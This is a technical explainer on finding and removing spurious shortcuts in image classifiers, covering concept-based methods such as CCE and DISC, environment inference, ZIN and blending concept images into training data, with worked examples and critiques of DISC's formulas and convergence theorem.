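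The full version has only a small lead over the simple one, and most of it comes from a single case. When the planted link was between dogs and chairs, the full version found "chair" in 98% of the mistakes and the simple one in 36%. Without that case, both average about 94%. The simple version did better in seven of the 20 cases, worse in six and equally well in seven. The full version has a clearer advantage when there are two shortcuts. Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 pictures of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds, and the simple version recommended adding water to a picture that already contained it. The full version's limits prevent this, but the evidence is a set of examples with no overall score.

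The control results vary a lot. "Water" was in the top three for 66% of the bird mistakes and "horse" for 50% of the dog mistakes, although nobody had planted either link in the control. The network might have learned these associations from ImageNet. A high rank is therefore evidence about the classifier, but it doesn't prove that the latest training data was skewed.

CCE also found links that a simple comparison of error rates could have missed. The classifier that had only seen elephants with buildings correctly classified 82% of 50 elephant images with a building and 72% of 50 without one. That gap is little more than one standard error, yet "building" was among the top three concepts for every mistake. The gap for snow was much larger, with 76% correct with snow and 12% without.

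Abid and colleagues also tested weaker links, because a link that holds for every training image is an extreme case. CCE still identified the planted concept in most of the 20 cases when only about 20% of the affected class's training images showed it. But all these tests used images that lacked the concept, so they did not cover the opposite mistake, such as calling a dog a cat because of the bed beneath it.

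In the medical examples, the concepts are present in the misclassified images, but the sign of the weight is harder to interpret. Abid and colleagues took a pneumothorax classifier trained only on frontal chest X-rays and examined 150 lateral (side-view) images that it misclassified. "Lateral view" had the largest negative weight in all 150. The training data contained no lateral images, so the classifier could not have learned to link that view to either diagnosis. A negative weight can therefore mean that a concept was absent from the training data. Here, the fix would be to add lateral images of both healthy and affected patients.

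### When several concepts fit the same mistakes

If every dog on a bed also has a pillow beside it, "pillow" gets the same error-rate difference as "bed". Only images of dogs with one but not the other could distinguish them. CCE has a similar problem because overlapping concepts have similar vectors. The penalty on total weight may put the weight on one of them or divide it among them, and either can make a concept look less important than it is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that the vectors also encode features that merely accompany a concept.

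Legitimate concepts can also rank highly. In the snow test, the top two concepts were sometimes "muzzle" and "dog", because making a misclassified dog more dog-like helps the model classify it correctly. This is partly why Abid and colleagues counted the top three concepts rather than only the first.

*RaVL* (2024) narrows the list before ranking it. For images that a vision-language model gets wrong, it discards visual features that rarely resemble the incorrect label more than the rest of the picture does. It then ranks the remaining features by the difference in accuracy with and without them. This should remove a pillow that happens to be near the bed, as long as the model doesn't associate pillows with cats.

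Another approach is to change each concept inside a model that predicts from concepts. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a concept bottleneck model, switch each concept off and on for its held-out mistakes, and measure how far the class probabilities move. If p is the model's estimate that the concept is present, the score for one image is

T = (1 − p) · D(off) + p · D(on)

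where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the original ones. They average T over the mistakes in each class and keep the highest-scoring concepts. The formula favours concepts that the model is unsure about. When p is close to 1, switching the concept on changes almost nothing, and switching it off counts for very little. A bed that the model detects with near certainty could therefore score low even if it caused the mistake.

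Konforti and colleagues then group the mistakes by their concept predictions. One group from Waterbirds contained landbirds on water that the model classified as waterbirds, and the main concept behind these errors was "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone did not explain these errors. The analysis depends on complete and accurate concept labels, which most image collections lack.

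### When there are too few mistakes

All these scores become unreliable when the model makes few mistakes. *Clarify* (2024) reports that Bias-to-Text gave "street lamp" a score of 3.32, based on a subgroup with one image, and "bamboo" a lower score of 2.85. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit tested their X-ray method on samples of 300 images. With some of the training labels wrong, the method found the failing group more accurately when that group made up 30% of the test images rather than 20%.

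Real exceptions are usually much rarer than that. In a held-out set of 1,000 images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, about 12 would be waterbirds on land, and the classifier would get some of those right. The official validation set has no such skew, so it contains more of the mistakes that reveal the shortcut, but balancing it required knowing the shortcut. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set so that the test would not rely on that knowledge.

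There are more training images, but a network that has memorised them makes no mistakes on them. Each error-rate difference is then zero, and so is the score that Zheng and colleagues calculate from training accuracy. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that give more weight to misclassified images. On the skin lesions, one such method, Just Train Twice, had an AUROC of 33.8%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC to the scarcity of images that contradict the shortcut.

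More held-out data may not help if it comes from the same source. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that a shortcut can stay hidden when the validation images have the same correlation as the training images. If none of the held-out dogs are on beds, the classifier can score perfectly on them and still misclassify a dog on a bed as a cat.

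## Scoring concepts by how much their role varies across the data

DISC searches the training data for shortcuts and doesn't need a collection of mistakes to start from. Wu and colleagues assume that a spurious concept helps predict the label in only some parts of the data, while a defining feature of the class helps everywhere. Suppose we split the cat pictures into indoor and outdoor photographs. A classifier trained on the indoor ones would probably learn to use beds and one trained on the outdoor ones would not, but both would learn to use ear shape. DISC treats a concept as suspect if its usefulness changes a lot from one subset to another.

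### Dividing the data into environments

The pictures aren't labelled as indoor or outdoor, so DISC has to find the subsets itself. It runs every training image through a classifier trained by ERM and records the encoder's output and the classifier's prediction. Within each class, it then groups images with similar records into k clusters. Wu and colleagues do this with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a mix of k bell-shaped distributions and finds the ones that fit best.

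The approach depends on even a biased network registering many features of an image, so that its internal representations can separate cats on beds from cats on sofas. The network's predictions help separate the images it gets wrong from those it gets right, but they add little if it has memorised its training images.

A cluster that contains only cats can't show whether beds help to tell cats from dogs. DISC therefore joins one cluster from each class to form an environment:

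G_j = G_j^(cat) ∪ G_j^(dog), for j = 1, …, k

With more classes, each environment contains one cluster from every class. DISC does the clustering once but shuffles the pairing on every pass through the data. On MetaShift, Wu and colleagues use two clusters per class and found that these matched the real groups well. If the match were exact, there would be two possible pairings:

| Pairing | Environment | Images | Share of cats |
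|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cats with sofas, dogs with benches | 376 | 61% |
| A | Cats with beds, dogs with bikes | 747 | 51% |
| B | Cats with sofas, dogs with bikes | 598 | 39% |
| B | Cats with beds, dogs with benches | 525 | 72% |

### From gradients to a score

DISC next works out how the classifier would change if it trained on one environment alone. It considers only the final linear layer and leaves the encoder fixed. If ω stands for the weights of that layer, the environment gradient matrix is

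M_j = ∇_ω E[ℓ(f(x), y)], averaged over the images in G_j

The matrix has one row for each class and one column for each number in the encoder's output. A gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The pull of concept i towards class y in environment j is then

T_ij(y) = −(v_i · M_jᵀ)_y

where v_i is the concept activation vector. Wu and colleagues call this quantity the concept tendency score. Their printed formula has no minus sign, an omission that matters for the choice of class.

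With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the pull reduces to a simple average. For cats and dogs it is

T_ij(cat) = average over G_j of (t − p)(v_i · z)

Here t is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, p is the classifier's probability for "cat", and z is the encoder's output. Each image contributes its score for the concept, multiplied by the difference between the correct label and the prediction. Early in training, p is close to 0.5 for every image, so a cat on a bed adds to the pull of "bed" towards "cat" about as much as a dog on a bed subtracts. If the environment has equal numbers of each animal, the pull is large when the cat images score much higher for "bed" than the dog images do.

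Later in training, the pull measures what the final layer would still learn from an environment rather than what the layer already relies on. Once the network fits its training images almost perfectly, t − p is close to zero, and so is every pull. Error rates on the training set have the same weakness.

It doesn't seem to have decided the outcome on the skin lesions. Wu and colleagues tracked the average score of the three leading concepts, which fell almost to zero for DISC but rose and stayed high for an ordinary ERM network. The comparison is rough because the scores also depend on the scale of each encoder's output.

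To find a concept's dominant class, DISC adds up the pulls over all environments and takes the class with the largest total:

y′_i = argmax_y Σ_j T_ij(y)

The concept sensitivity is the variance of the pulls towards that class:

S_i = Var_j [T_ij(y′_i)]

Doubling the length of a concept vector doubles its pulls and quadruples its sensitivity, so the ranking is meaningful only if all the vectors have the same length.

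### An example with three environments

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier has three environments, and the three concepts below all have "cat" as their dominant class. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Pull in environment 1 | In 2 | In 3 | Average pull | Sensitivity | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.127 | 0.82 |
| wrinkled | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
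| ear shape | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

For "bed", the pulls differ from their average by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The average of the squared differences is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04)/3, or 0.127. "Ear shape" has the largest average pull of the three concepts but the smallest sensitivity, because its pull hardly changes. Ranking by average pull would have marked the one legitimate feature as the most likely to be spurious.

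The last column determines how often DISC draws images of each concept to blend into the other classes. The probability of drawing concept i for class y is

P_i^(y) = S_i H_i^(y) / Σ_l S_l H_l^(y)

where H_i^(y) is 1 if y is the dominant class of concept i and 0 if it isn't. The three sensitivities add up to 0.155, so "bed" gets 0.127/0.155, or 0.82. Squaring the differences concentrates the probability on the leading concept. With standard deviations in place of variances, "bed" would get 0.64, "wrinkled" 0.29 and "ear shape" 0.07.

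The probabilities for a class always add up to one, however small the sensitivities are. If all three sensitivities were a thousand times smaller, the last column would be the same, and DISC would blend in as many beds as before. So DISC has no sensitivity threshold below which it stops flagging concepts. A class can end up with no flagged concepts only if no concept has that class as its dominant one, or if every sensitivity is exactly zero.

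The probabilities also can't be compared between classes, because the formula works within each class. If "bench" were the only concept assigned to "dog", its probability would be 1 even with a sensitivity of 0.001. The sensitivities are a better guide to how serious a shortcut is, since they at least shrink when the differences between environments shrink.

### The sign of the gradient

The method section of the DISC paper defines M_j as the gradient of the loss and multiplies it by the concept vector without changing the sign. Wu and colleagues do the same in their conference slides, apart from a constant factor λ. The proof in the appendix of the paper uses the opposite sign. There M_j equals

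Xᵀ(y − Xβ)/B

for a batch of B images X with labels y and model weights β. That is the negative of the gradient of the squared loss, apart from a factor of two.

With two classes, the pulls towards "cat" and "dog" are opposites because the two probabilities sum to one. Their variances are therefore equal, and the sensitivity is the same with either sign. However, the sign changes which class is dominant. In the example, the pulls of "bed" towards "cat" add up to 1.2. With the sign in the method section, they would add up to −1.2 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog". DISC would then assign "bed" to "dog" and blend beds into the cat pictures, which would strengthen the link it is meant to break. With more than two classes, as in the 62 categories of FMoW, choosing the wrong class can also change the sensitivity, because DISC uses the variance of that class's pulls.

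The appendix has the sign Wu and colleagues evidently intended. They describe M_j as the change in the weights that an environment would cause, and training moves the weights against the gradient, so M_j needs a minus sign. Their published lists, which put "bed" under "cat" and "bamboo" under "landbird", also fit this sign. Anyone who implements DISC from the printed formulas should add the minus sign and check the result on a dataset with a known shortcut.

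### How many clusters, and how much noise

Wu and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares how close an image is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. If a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, the score for the image is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

An image's silhouette score approaches 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. Averaging this score over all images rates each candidate number of clusters without group labels. Choosing the number this way gave two clusters per class on MetaShift and three on Waterbirds, FMoW and ISIC. In Wu and colleagues' released code, the user sets this number. The silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so it can't show that a class has no meaningful subsets.

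Results depend on the number of clusters, but apparently not very strongly. Wu and colleagues report that DISC beat the best competing method over a wide range of cluster numbers on most datasets, and that the silhouette score mostly rose and fell with test performance. About three clusters generally worked best. Wu and colleagues suggest that with more clusters, the sensitivities start to reflect unimportant differences. For ISIC, the comparison covers only one of the train-test splits.

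A small number of clusters means that each variance comes from two or three values. With two environments, the sensitivity is just the square of half the difference between the pulls. Each pull is itself an estimate, because DISC computes M_j from a small batch of images to save time. If τ² is the variance of the sampling error in each pull, the expected sensitivity is

E[S] = true variance + (1 − 1/k) τ²

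The extra term is never negative, so repeating the calculation doesn't remove it. In the example, if the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.2, a concept whose true pull is identical in all three environments will have an average sensitivity of 0.027, the same as "wrinkled". Adding up the sensitivities over many passes, as Wu and colleagues did for the skin lesions, reduces the effect of random variation between batches but keeps this baseline.

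Training batches held 16 images on MetaShift and ISIC, 32 on Waterbirds and 10 on FMoW. If the batches for the gradients are the same size, the gradients must be quite noisy on FMoW, because a batch of 10 images leaves out at least 52 of the 62 categories. Wu and colleagues join clusters from every class so that every environment contains every label, and such small batches would undo that.

### Concepts that the variance misjudges

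The strongest shortcuts can get the lowest sensitivity scores. If every training cat lay on a bed and no dog did, the influence of "bed" would be about the same in every environment, and its sensitivity would be as low as that of "ear shape". DISC would then treat the bed as a defining feature of cats. Wu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that some cats appear without a bed. These exceptions must also be more common in some environments than in others, and the convergence proof for DISC also assumes this. If 5% of the cats in every cluster lacked a bed, the influence of "bed" would still be constant.

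MetaShift comes close to this case. Every training cat was photographed with a sofa or a bed, so nearly all are indoors. The "bed" concept can vary between the two clusters of cats, but a concept for indoor scenes would hardly vary, even though it may be the broader shortcut. Abid and colleagues' method, CCE, could find links this strong because it had pictures without the planted concept, which DISC lacks.

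In their slides, Wu and colleagues describe constant importance across subsets as a necessary condition of an ideal model. It isn't sufficient, since a classifier that relied on beds equally in every subset would also meet it.

DISC can also make the opposite error with legitimate features that only part of a class has. For example, beagles have floppy ears but huskies don't. If the clusters separate the breeds, "floppy ears" will pull strongly towards "dog" in one environment and hardly at all in another, so DISC will count it as spurious. The same could happen with a diagnostic sign that appears in only some melanomas.

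The mix of classes in an environment also affects the scores. If every cat and dog in MetaShift scored exactly 1 for "furry", the concept would not help tell the classes apart. At the start of training, when p is 0.5 for every image, its pull towards "cat" in each environment would be the share of cats minus 0.5. Pairing B in the table above would give pulls of −0.11 and 0.22 and a sensitivity of 0.028, while pairing A would give a sensitivity of 0.003. This tenfold difference comes entirely from which clusters DISC joined. Drawing equal numbers of cats and dogs from each environment would remove it.

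Finally, the clusters may not separate the relevant groups. Wu and colleagues found that the clusters on Waterbirds captured only part of the difference in background, and they note that good environments are hard to find when group sizes are so uneven. So few of the training waterbirds are on land that a cluster can include them without changing much. Wu and colleagues take DISC's good results there as a sign that it tolerates imprecise environments, but the upweighting and the narrow choice of concepts on this dataset could also have made up for poor clusters.

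Wu and colleagues also compared the concepts for landbirds with those from CCE and found the two sets similar. This is some evidence that the variance picks up a real shortcut, although both methods use concept activation vectors and could make the same errors.

### Whether inferred environments can identify a shortcut

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution about environments that come from the data alone. It proves that images and labels are not enough to tell spurious features from invariant ones, which it defines as the direct causes of the label. Its counterexample has two binary features, such as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, and two environments of equal size.

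In one version of the data, shape is the true feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour is spurious and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other version, colour is the true feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Once the environments are merged, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% in both versions, and each combination of shape, colour and label is as common in one version as in the other. No method can therefore distinguish the versions using the merged data alone. Labelling the environments makes them easy to distinguish, because only the spurious feature's match rate changes between environments.

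Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both versions and tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) used the true environments to search for features that predict the label the same way in all of them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) had to infer the environments from a biased ERM model. Learning from Failure (LfF) gave more weight to images that a biased network misclassified.

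| Method | Environments given | Test accuracy when shape is the true feature | Test accuracy when colour is the true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the true feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL appears to succeed in one column and fail in the other because it treated shape as the true feature in both versions, which happened to be right only in the first.

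Under the theorem, DISC can work only with some assumption beyond the data, and the premise about variation is that assumption. Lin and colleagues identify the same assumption in earlier methods, which rely on spurious features differing more between clusters than causal features do. People also supply information when they choose the concept categories.

Lin and colleagues then asked what extra information would be enough. Their own method, also called ZIN, divides the data using an additional variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Under some technical assumptions, two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for it to find the invariant features X_v. The first is that no division ρ(Z) may add information about the label to what those features already provide:

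H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v)

H is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label Y remains. The second condition is that each spurious feature's relation to the label changes in at least one division.

The first condition can fail if the division depends on the images and labels, as it does in EIIL. The proof concerns ZIN's procedure, but DISC also divides the data this way and can have the same problem. Suppose one environment contains floppy-eared dogs and outdoor cats, and the other contains pointy-eared dogs and indoor cats. Pointed ears identify a cat with certainty in the first environment but barely help distinguish cats from dogs in the second. Ear shape is a legitimate feature whose role varies only because of how the clustering divided the dogs.

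A biased starting model can also cause problems. In simulated data, Lin and colleagues let a spurious feature match the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and less often in the second. When the match rate fell to 90% and the true feature was right 80% of the time, EIIL raised the worst test accuracy from ERM's 7.6% to 59.4%. When the match rate fell to 70% and the true feature was right 90% of the time, EIIL lowered the worst test accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%. The true feature predicted the label better on average in this second setting, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the ERM model had learned both features, so its errors no longer separated the data by the spurious one. DISC may be less fragile because it clusters the model's representations rather than relying only on its errors, but its environments still depend on what an ERM model learned.

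Extra information helped on real photographs. Lin and colleagues trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. Worst test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. ZIN never received the gender labels, but it could divide the images by other labels such as "young", "blond hair" and "eyeglasses". It did no better than ERM with one of these labels, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which did have the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

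DISC could use such information as well. For example, each FMoW image comes with a world region, and these regions could replace the clusters as environments. But the variable must not help predict the label. After training on other continents, ZIN classified land cover in Africa with 66.1% accuracy when it divided the data by location and 62.5% when it divided them by climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to climate being partly informative about land cover.

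## Mixing concept images into the classes that lack them

When DISC finds that "bed" is a spurious concept for "cat", it changes the training pictures of dogs. It takes a photograph of a dog and a generated picture of a bed, blends them pixel by pixel, and trains the network to classify the result as a dog. If X is a training image with label Y, and C is a concept image, the new training example is

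X′ = λX + (1 − λ)C, Y′ = Y

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets a label in that ratio. DISC keeps the label "dog" whole, because a bed should carry no information about which animal is in the picture.

### Why DISC adds beds instead of removing them

Deleting the beds from the cat pictures would also break the link, but Wu and colleagues decided against this because removal "could introduce more noise and make the model overfit". They cite *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), which makes the slightly different argument that accuracy can fall even when the data has no noise and the removal leaves the legitimate features untouched.

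Their simplest example has two legitimate features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the analysis assumes that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which has a smaller sum of squares. But s contains αz₂, so the second model implicitly gives z₂ a weight of α. The correct weight for z₂ is 2, so the model that uses the spurious feature is closer to it for any α between 0 and 4.

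Khani and Liang also trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
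| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. Since DISC is meant to improve the worst group, the drop in average accuracy is weak evidence against removal. In a more relevant result from the same paper, accuracy under the least favourable earrings value fell from 68.5% to 66.7% when the network could no longer use hair colour. Removing the hair-colour shortcut made the network slightly more dependent on earrings, which is a reason to treat several concepts together.

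There is also a practical argument for adding concepts. To delete a bed from a photograph, someone has to outline it and fill in the background, whereas DISC already has 200 pictures of beds. Wu and colleagues say in their conference slides that the alternative of upweighting the pictures without beds becomes difficult when there are several spurious features. For example, there may be few cat pictures with no beds, curtains or wrinkled cloth.

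However, Khani and Liang also prove that a balanced dataset is not enough to make a model ignore a spurious feature. In one of their examples, the spurious feature s equals 1 in both training cases, while y is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Although s can't help tell the cases apart, the fitted model gives it a weight of 1/3, because the model has no constant term and s partly acts as one. These results hold when there are fewer training examples than features, and in a test on pairs of handwritten digits, the effect of removing the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. DISC can also have fewer examples than features, since MetaShift has 1,123 training images and the final layer of ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers, although blending creates new variants of each image.

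### One epoch of training

The released code requires a network trained with ERM before DISC starts. Wu and colleagues say that DISC then trains a network from random weights, which suggests that the ERM network is used only to produce the clusters. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, has four steps.

1. Shuffle the pairing of the clusters to form new environments.
2. Run the concept images through the current encoder and fit the concept activation vectors again.
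3. Take a batch of original training images from each environment, compute the sensitivity and dominant class of every concept, and convert these into sampling probabilities for each class.
4. For each class y, draw a batch of images that do not belong to y, blend each with a concept image drawn from the probabilities for y, and update the whole network.

With two classes, the batch for "cat" consists entirely of dog images, which receive the concepts that go with cats. The batch for "dog" consists entirely of cat images, which receive concepts such as benches and trees. With the 62 classes of FMoW, each batch can contain images from the other 61 classes.

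The published pseudocode and the text differ on how often the third step happens. Read literally, the pseudocode recomputes the sensitivities after one batch per class, which is every two updates when the classes are cats and dogs. According to the text, this happens once per epoch, or about every 70 updates on MetaShift with batches of 16. The text is probably right, because refitting the vectors can require encoding tens of thousands of concept images, which is far too many to encode every two updates.

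The pseudocode updates the network on blended images only. The instructions for the code that Wu and colleagues released describe mixing concept images with the training set and updating on the "balanced dataset", which could also include unmixed photographs. The difference could matter because, under the pseudocode, fewer than one blended image in 100 is more than 95% dog photograph, so the network would hardly ever train on the kind of clear picture used in the test. Anyone reimplementing DISC could compare both versions.

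Single-class batches also cause two other problems. An update on dogs alone can reduce the loss by raising the "dog" score for every picture, and the next update, on cats alone, pushes that score back down. ResNet-50 also normalises its internal values by their average over the batch during training, and that average will differ between dog and cat batches. Combining the two batches before each update would avoid both problems.

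Alternating between the classes gives them equal weight, even when one is much larger. Waterbirds has 3,682 training images of landbirds and 1,113 of waterbirds, so each waterbird image would count about 3.3 times as much as each landbird image. Some of DISC's gain on that dataset could come from this class balancing, which doesn't depend on the concepts.

A class may also have no concepts assigned to it. This is likely for FMoW, where the four categories used contain fewer than 100 concepts in total, shared among 62 classes. For a class with no concepts, the formula for the sampling probabilities divides zero by zero, and the pseudocode doesn't specify what to do.

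### The numbers for 100 dogs

With the sampling probabilities in the invented three-environment example, about 82 out of 100 dog images will receive a bed, 17 a wrinkled texture and 1 a picture of ears. The number of beds will vary by about four between sets of 100. A batch of 16 dog images will get around 13 beds and 3 wrinkled textures, and roughly one batch in six will include a picture of ears.

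The mixing proportion λ comes from a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1 with density 6λ(1 − λ). The probability that λ is below some value x is

P(λ < x) = 3x² − 2x³

For x = 0.25 this gives 0.156.

| Share of the blend from the dog photograph | Images out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | 16 |
| 25% to 50% | 34 |
| 50% to 75% | 34 |
| Over 75% | 16 |

The dog photograph therefore supplies half of the mixed image on average. The concept picture is stronger in half of the images, and in 16 the dog is only faintly visible over a bed, though the label is still "dog".

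Other implementations keep more of the original image. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.mixup.mixup*, part of a library for training neural networks, swaps the two proportions if needed so that the original always supplies at least half. With Beta(2,2), that rule would raise the original's average share from 50% to 69%. Enouen and Galhotra fix the original's share at 75% when they blend in pictures from the DISC bank.

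DISC describes its aim as balance, but no step is designed to make beds equally common in the two classes. On MetaShift, 380 of the 611 training cats, or 62%, came from pictures with beds. Suppose an unblended bed has a strength of 1 and no dog picture contains one. Before the repair, the average bed strength is 0.62 among cats and 0 among dogs. Blending benches and trees into the cat pictures halves the cat average to 0.31. If 82% of the dogs receive a bed at half strength, the dog average rises to 0.41. The averages are now much closer, but beds are slightly more typical of dogs than of cats.

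Recomputing the sensitivities might not correct an overshoot, because DISC computes them on the original images. If the network began to treat beds as a sign of dogs, it would misclassify more of the cats on beds. Those errors would increase the measured pull of "bed" towards "cat", and DISC could then blend even more beds into the dog pictures. The skin-lesion results show no sign of this feedback loop, since the largest sensitivities there fell almost to zero.

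### What the network can learn from a blended picture

A blended image looks like a double exposure. The bed is transparent and lies across the dog's face as well as behind its body, without shadows or a realistic scale. The dog's outline may remain visible, but fine details such as the shape of an eye or the hook of a beak are easily lost. The rest of the photograph also fades, including the bench or bicycle that appears with the dogs, so DISC also partly removes spurious features.

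Mixing in concept images may also make the label wrong. If the dots that DISC blends into pictures of benign skin lesions look more like a symptom of melanoma than like gel bubbles, the network learns to ignore a real sign of the disease.

Blending could also create a new shortcut. Under the pseudocode, every transparent bed is in a dog picture, while the solid beds remain in the cat pictures. A network that can distinguish the two kinds of bed could learn to treat transparent beds as evidence for "dog" and still treat solid beds as evidence for "cat". The first rule would be useless on real photographs, and the second is the fault that retraining was meant to remove. The repair works only to the extent that the encoder represents generated, half-transparent beds and photographed beds similarly. The improvement on MetaShift's shelf pictures doesn't show whether it does, because that test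 doesn't involve dogs on beds.

Pasting a cut-out bed into part of the picture would leave the rest of the photograph at full contrast. The bed could also cover the dog's head, and its edges would give the network a new way to recognise altered images. *Decompose and Compose* (2024) is a method of this kind that combines parts of images to produce more examples of under-represented groups. It depends on cutting in the right place, since a piece of bed with a cat's tail on it would add evidence of a cat to a picture labelled "dog".

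Generating a whole scene, such as a dog lying on a bed, can give the bed a natural size and position. But the generator must also depict the dog accurately, and if only the dogs on beds are synthetic, the classifier may learn to recognize the class by traces of the generator. *SGD-Mix* (2026) combines a fine-tuned diffusion model (a kind of image generator) with saliency (an estimate of which regions matter most for the classification) to produce varied images whose labels remain accurate. Its tests include robustness to changed backgrounds.

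Jain and colleagues generate images from captions of the pictures a model gets wrong. Wu and colleagues object that a captioning model may perform poorly on unfamiliar data and that skin lesions are hard to describe in words. Blending is easier to apply to such images because it doesn't need a caption or a plausible scene, but the results look less like real images.

### The convergence theorem

Wu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the repair works. It replaces the deep network with a linear model that already receives a number for every concept. The label y is 1 or −1, and the two classes are equally common. The causal concepts, those that define the class, follow

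x_inv = yμ + noise

where each entry of μ is the strength of one causal concept. The spurious concepts follow

x_spu = γ_y⁽ⁱ⁾ + noise

where each entry of γ_y⁽ⁱ⁾ is 1 if the concept is present in environment i of class y, and 0 if it is absent. In the test data γ is zero, so the spurious concepts contain only noise. Both ERM and DISC minimise the squared error and use the sign of the output to choose a class.

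Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. The classes have no spurious concepts in common, and the presence of each spurious concept varies between environments, with a variance above some fixed positive number.
2. As the number of causal concepts grows, the largest entry of μ tends to zero. The noise in the causal concepts has a variance that stays within fixed bounds.
3. The number of training images grows much faster than the number of causal concepts, and the number of spurious concepts is fixed.

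With enough training images, DISC then converges exponentially fast, and with a probability that tends to 1 its test error satisfies

P(DISC is wrong) < P(ERM is wrong)

The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement.

The proof first shows that the sensitivities of the causal concepts tend to zero while those of the spurious concepts don't, so DISC almost always draws a spurious concept. Blending then makes the two classes more alike in their spurious concepts, which reduces the weights γ̂ that the model gives them. Finally, if the noise has unit variance, the test error is

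Φ(−μ̂ᵀμ / √(‖μ̂‖² + ‖γ̂‖²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ̂ contains the weights on the causal concepts. Since the spurious concepts are pure noise in the test, smaller weights on them mean fewer errors.

The second assumption does much of the work. In the proof's expression for the pull of a causal concept j, the only part that changes between environments is μⱼ multiplied by the contribution of the spurious concepts. If the bed already explains the label in one environment, there is less left for ear shape to explain there. The sensitivity of the causal concept is therefore

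Sⱼ = μⱼ² · Varᵢ(γ̂ᵀγ_y⁽ⁱ⁾)

A hundred causal concepts of strength 0.1 have the same combined strength as one concept of strength 1 (‖μ‖ = 1 in both cases). If "bed" has a weight of 0.4 and appears in one of two environments, the variance is 0.04. Each weak concept then has a sensitivity of 0.0004, while the strong one has a sensitivity of 0.04. Causal concepts score low because the theorem's assumption rules out the strong concept. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a class with one strong defining feature, such as a zebra's stripes, and DISC might blend that feature into the other classes.

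The first assumption suits MetaShift, where Liang and Zou paired cats and dogs with different objects. Wu and colleagues cite the clusters on that dataset as support for the assumption. It fits Waterbirds less well, because each class has some training images on the other's usual background. If the clustering separates those images from the rest, both classes have water and land environments.

The third assumption excludes the case Khani and Liang studied, in which there are fewer examples than features, so the theorem doesn't refute their objection that balanced data may not be enough. The theorem also assumes that the concept image contains only a bed and that blending leaves the dog at full strength. Its test data are favourable too, because they resemble MetaShift's shelf pictures, where the training objects are largely absent, more than the waterbirds on land or the skin-lesion test,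 where the spurious link is reversed. A smaller weight on the spurious concepts should also help in those tests, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

There is also a gap in the proof. To show that the weights shrink, it averages γ_y⁽ⁱ⁾ over the environments and states that every entry of the average is 0 or 1. But the first assumption requires the concept to be present in some environments and absent from others, so its average must lie between 0 and 1. This can reverse the conclusion. With one spurious concept per class, the proof's formula gives "bed" a weight of

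d / (1 + d²)

where d is the average presence of beds among cats minus that among dogs. In the table below, beds appear in just one environment of the cats. DISC always draws "bed" for the dogs, at an average strength of 0.5, and does the equivalent for the cats.

| Environments | Average presence among cats | Weight of "bed" under ERM | Weight after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
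| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.28 |

With five environments, blending overshoots so far that the model relies on beds more than before, but now as a sign of a dog. In this simple case, the weight on beds shrinks with the two or three clusters per class that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments.

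## Counting concepts in each class and evening out the counts

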